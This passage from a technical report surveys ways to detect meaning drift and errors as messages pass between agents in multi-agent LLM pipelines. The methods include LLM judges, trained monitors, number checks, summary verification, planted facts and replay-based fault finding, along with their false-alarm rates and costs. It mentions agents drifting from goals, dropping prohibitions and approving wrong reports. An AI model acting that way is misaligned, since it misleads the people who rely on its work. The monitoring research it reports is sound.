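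Results were more discouraging in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), where none of five kinds of detector, including the cumulative sum, gave early warning that held up across models. Three models tracked changing quantities, such as warehouse stock, through 100-turn dialogues and answered a question with a known answer at each turn. With the full history in context, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. The replies stayed much more coherent than accurate, and GPT-4o mini's repeated replies to the same question became more alike. In the main version, the detectors used a 20-turn average, so most of the accuracy may have been lost before they had a first value.

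Accuracy stayed 0.52 to 0.59 higher when software replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. This supports keeping the reference outside the conversation. However, an exact solver wrote those summaries, and few real tasks have such a solver.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a pipeline makes 1,000 handoffs and 1% of them contain a harmful change. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless handoffs raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag less than 1% of the harmless handoffs.

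False alarms also accumulate within a run. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per handoff, 64% of faithful runs with 20 handoffs would trigger at least one, if the errors are independent. Sending each alarm to a second check with the same error rates would leave about 8 true and 2 or 3 false alarms per 1,000 handoffs. This estimate also assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is unlikely if both are LLM judges answering the same question about the same message.

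A detection rate of 90% may be optimistic too. Dubey first assumed that an LLM judge would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases, but when tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. At those rates, only about one alarm in ten in the example would be real. The judge found all 21 cases of goal drift, but only 18% of the cases in which an agent received corrupted content.

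Training a model for the task helps. Zhang and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter monitor raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful runs and named the exact faulty step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right step nearly as often (54.0%) but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful runs. The monitor was trained on runs from the same collection, but it also named the right step more often than GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, Who&When (57.7% compared with 38.1%). Who&When contains only failed runs, so it can't show whether the low false-alarm rate carries over. Labelling the faulty step in thousands of runs is also expensive. *PrefixGuard* (2026) aims to avoid such labelling by training a monitor on records that often show only whether the run finally succeeded.

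A threshold set for one model may not work for another either. Dubey's alarm, set up for a Qwen model, went off in 75% of healthy runs when used with a Llama model on the same tasks. Setting it up again on healthy Llama runs largely restored its ability to distinguish healthy runs from failed ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that old calibration guarantees may no longer hold after a system changes. Developers who replace a model in their pipeline should therefore expect to collect new healthy runs. These should be as long as the real runs, because short tests predict long runs poorly.

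Ordinary software can avoid much of this trouble by running checks on the record. Dubey's programs recalculated each run's stated total from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. They caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the cumulative alarm caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 healthy runs. On 120 later runs, the programs caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. Even with no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2%.

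For the battery message, a program could confirm that "15 hours" appears in the record and that Legal has replied before publication, but it could not easily tell that "reaches" had replaced "may reach".

### Checking before the text changes form

A wrong number is easiest to find before an agent turns it into prose. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, ICML 2026 workshop) shows this with a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency. In the paper's example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the report.

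The experiment inserted 346 errors into the researcher's output across 140 questions, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then looked for the errors at each stage.

| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o without a reference | Found by matching numbers with reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
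| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

These rates count all 346 errors at every stage, including any that a later agent had dropped or corrected, so part of the decline may come from errors that were no longer there to find.

A better model helps, but it can still miss errors that look plausible, such as a cost that is off by 13%. Without a reference to check against, Qwen3.5-397B found 87% of the errors in the researcher's figures, including 98% of the wrong percentages but only 86% of the wrong dollar amounts.

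Singh and Pawar then tested where to put the check. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with a check after the last agent and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. The final check was at a disadvantage because it could only flag errors, while the checks at handoffs also passed corrections to the next agent. A final check that sent the report back for correction would presumably leave far fewer errors. All the checks had reference values for the numbers, which a real pipeline would have only if it kept the filings and could look them up.

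The check after the researcher was the most useful. It caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors are nearly impossible to recover once they are in prose, because the last check caught only 10.7% of all errors. But only 24.6% of the errors were still in the writer's text by then. Of the errors remaining at each check, the three checks caught about 78%, 74% and 43%, so detection does get worse, but by less than in the paper's figures.

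These results support a check just before the pipeline turns facts into calculations, and another before it turns calculations into prose. Every error in this experiment entered at the first stage, but an early check can't replace later ones, because the wrong approval statuses in *EAIR* mostly began later, in the customer database. Developers should therefore also check wherever a message changes form, such as when an agent turns a note into a database entry.

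### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

After a compaction, the agent's behaviour is poor evidence of whether the summary is accurate. If the summary wrongly includes an instruction to edit every file, the agent will do so, and its actions will match its instructions. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the agent continue with its full history while another process writes the summary. The agent usually takes two to four more steps in that time. An LLM judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan.

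If the judge rejects the summary, the software repairs the missing or distorted part. In one browsing run with ordinary compaction, the agent had partly verified a candidate called Tom and had not yet checked two others. The summary kept only those two, so the agent never returned to Tom, the right answer. About 90% of the compaction failures in the study were omissions like this one. Comparing any summary with its source would find hundreds of omissions, and the agent's next steps help show which ones matter.

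Slipstream raised task success in all 12 settings tested, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. With Qwen3.5-9B on coding problems, for example, success rose from 22.0% to 30.8% at one compaction threshold. Running the two processes in parallel without the judge gave about the same accuracy as ordinary compaction, so the improvement came from the judge's check. The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries in coding and 1.0% to 3.5% in web research.

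The method depends on errors showing up quickly. The share of errors that first affected the agent's behaviour at the next step was 97% in web research and 60% in coding, where 88% did so within three steps. These figures cover only errors that visibly changed what the agent did. If a summary drops a ban that becomes relevant 50 steps later, the next three steps may contain no sign of the omission. The coding agents compacted at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far earlier than most coding agents do, and both models were fairly small. The improvement could be smaller for a strong model that compacts rarely.

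### Planted facts and questions

A developer can check for drift without judging the real content by planting a fact with a known answer and seeing whether it gets through the handoffs. Names tend to survive better than hedges, so the planted material should include a tentative claim, a ban and a word with an unusual meaning.

A few planted facts reliably reveal only large losses. If a pipeline loses 10% of them, five planted facts have a 41% chance of exposing at least one loss, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. The developer can spread them over many runs, but the result then describes the pipeline as a whole and is weak evidence of whether the current message is correct. Planted facts can also end up in the finished work, so it is safer to use them in test runs than in real ones.

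Software can test the actual message by questioning a copy of the agent that will receive it. Before the writing agent starts, the software gives its copy the message and asks, "May the product page include the battery figure today?" If the copy answers yes and the reference contains no approval, the software holds the message back. Using a copy keeps the question out of the real agent's context, where it would serve as a reminder. Şenol's dialogues indirectly support this approach, because questions with known answers revealed a collapse that coherence measures largely missed.

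### Finding the faulty hop

After an alarm or a failure, the developer needs to know which handoff caused it, but language models are still unreliable at working this out from a transcript. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of short runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of long runs, which average 29. They named the responsible agent more reliably, in 57% to 82% of the long runs. The long-run percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, so differences between the models mean little.

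Part of the problem is that Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers can't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They collected 220 failures with complete records. An agent that could search these records named the right step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. A handoff can't be judged for drift without the text its writer received.

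*Debugging multi-agent AI*, a blog post by Sentry, which sells monitoring tools, describes a pipeline in which one agent's web search returned a single generic result. The agent's brief was thin as a result, and another agent two steps later wrote a lopsided analysis. Every step reported success, so the developer found the cause only by reading the tool outputs at each step.

A developer can test where the meaning changed by restoring the original wording in the message at one hop and running the later agents again. If the result is now right, the damage was already in that message. If it is still wrong, some damage happens later. When only one of eight hops is at fault, the developer can find it in three replays by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. The replays need a test environment so that agents don't repeat real actions, such as sending an email.

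*DoVer* (2025) uses this idea for debugging. It edits the suspected step, replays the run and measures whether the outcome improves. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a version that replays from a step as soon as its suspicion score passes a threshold. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' tests, replay raised the share of correctly identified steps only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Replay results are also hard to interpret because agents behave differently each time. In Dubey's experiments, rerunning failed runs from an earlier point, with no other change, fixed 16% of them. A developer therefore needs several replays with the restored message and several without it before concluding that a hop caused the failure.

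The definition of the faulty step also matters. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, Chen, Wang and colleagues count the verifier's step as the cause. A developer tracing drift would want to find both steps.

### Rath's stability index

Rath's Agent Stability Index looks for gradual changes in how agents behave over many interactions. It averages 12 measures in four groups, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

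$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,\bar{C} + 0.25\,\bar{T} + 0.25\,\bar{I} + 0.20\,\bar{B}$$

$\bar{C}$ is the average consistency of responses, $\bar{T}$ covers tool use, $\bar{I}$ covers coordination between agents, and $\bar{B}$ covers behaviour such as output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in. Software computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

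The weights make the index insensitive to a change in meaning alone. Semantic similarity is one of three measures in $\bar{C}$, so it counts for 10% of the total. If it fell from 1 to 0 while every other measure stayed at 1, the index would be 0.90, which would not trigger an alarm. A pipeline with five handoffs would also finish long before the first window was full.

All of Rath's results come from a simulation of 847 workflows, including the figures for how often drift occurs, how much it lowers task success (from 87.3% to 50.6%) and how well three remedies work. These results don't show that the index would detect drift in a real system, or that 0.75 is a sensible threshold.

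### Which methods have warned in time

These methods can detect a change of meaning only after it happens, at best before it leads to a wrong action or final output.

| Method | Evidence of a timely warning |
|---|---|
| Matching numbers at each handoff | Shown for inserted errors, with reference values available |
| Comparing a summary with the agent's next steps | Shown in coding and web research, with higher task success |
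| Recalculating results from the record | Shown on live runs, before delivery of the answer |
| Trained monitor that reads the run so far | Shown on recorded runs, without stopping or repairing any |
| Cumulative-sum alarm | Shown for abrupt failures, but it missed slow drift |
| Coherence and consistency scores | Tested without finding a reliable warning |
| Planted facts and questions to the receiver | Used in benchmarks, but only proposed here for live handoffs |
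| Agent Stability Index | Simulated only |

### After an alarm

If the record contains the original wording, software can restore it in the message, which is safer than asking an agent to make the correction. In the financial pipeline, the checks gave the next agent the right number, but in 33% of the cases they caught, the agent removed the wrong number without inserting the right one. The resulting gaps probably explain why these reports scored lower for quality than reports with only a final check (3.93 versus 4.44 out of 5). The score measured internal consistency, so having fewer false numbers did not raise it.

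Correcting the message isn't enough if other agents have already used it, because their plans and calculations may still depend on the error. The pipeline then has to return to a point before the faulty handoff. Dubey tested this on 55 failed runs by restarting each from the last step that gathered facts. A plain rerun gave a correct result in 16% of them, compared with 45% when the agent was told which check had failed and 36% when it was given the detailed finding, which often included the correct total. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73% and broke no run that had been correct. The errors were mostly in totals, which an agent can recalculate. A rerun doesn't help when a broken tool returns the same wrong data again.

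Asking the sender makes sense when the record is ambiguous, such as when "figure" could mean a number or a chart. The sender should quote the passage it relied on, since it may otherwise repeat its own misreading. If nobody can settle the question, the pipeline should stop before any action it can't undo. But stopping at every alarm would be wasteful, because later steps often catch an error, as they did in most of the affected sales runs in *EAIR*. An agent can often keep working on a draft while a check runs, as long as it doesn't publish anything.

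### What checking costs

Simple checks add little running time. Dubey's cumulative alarm takes less than a millisecond per step, and the three number checks in the financial pipeline added about 0.9 seconds in total, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for each agent. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a method that locates faulty steps without generating text takes 79% less time than the fastest method that uses a language model.

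LLM judges are more expensive, and the cost depends on how much they read. If a run has 30 steps of 1,000 tokens each and a monitor rereads the whole run after every step, it processes 465,000 tokens to check a 30,000-token run. Caching lowers the price of rereading, but a judge that reads only the reference and the new message avoids most of the rereading. Slipstream's judge reads the summary and the next few steps, which amount to 3.6% to 6.8% of the full context. Because the agent no longer waits for the summary, its tasks finished 11% to 40% sooner than with ordinary compaction. The server needs enough spare capacity to run the agent and write the summary at the same time.

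Early warnings can also save tokens. Li, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, used simple warning signals such as loops and searches that found little new information. In failed runs with a warning, agents used an average of 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning. In a pilot with ten tasks, the system responded to warnings by varying its searches or requiring evidence, and the share of tokens used after a warning fell from 64% to 30%. These signals detect wasted effort, so they may miss an agent that works efficiently but has lost a prohibition it was supposed to follow.
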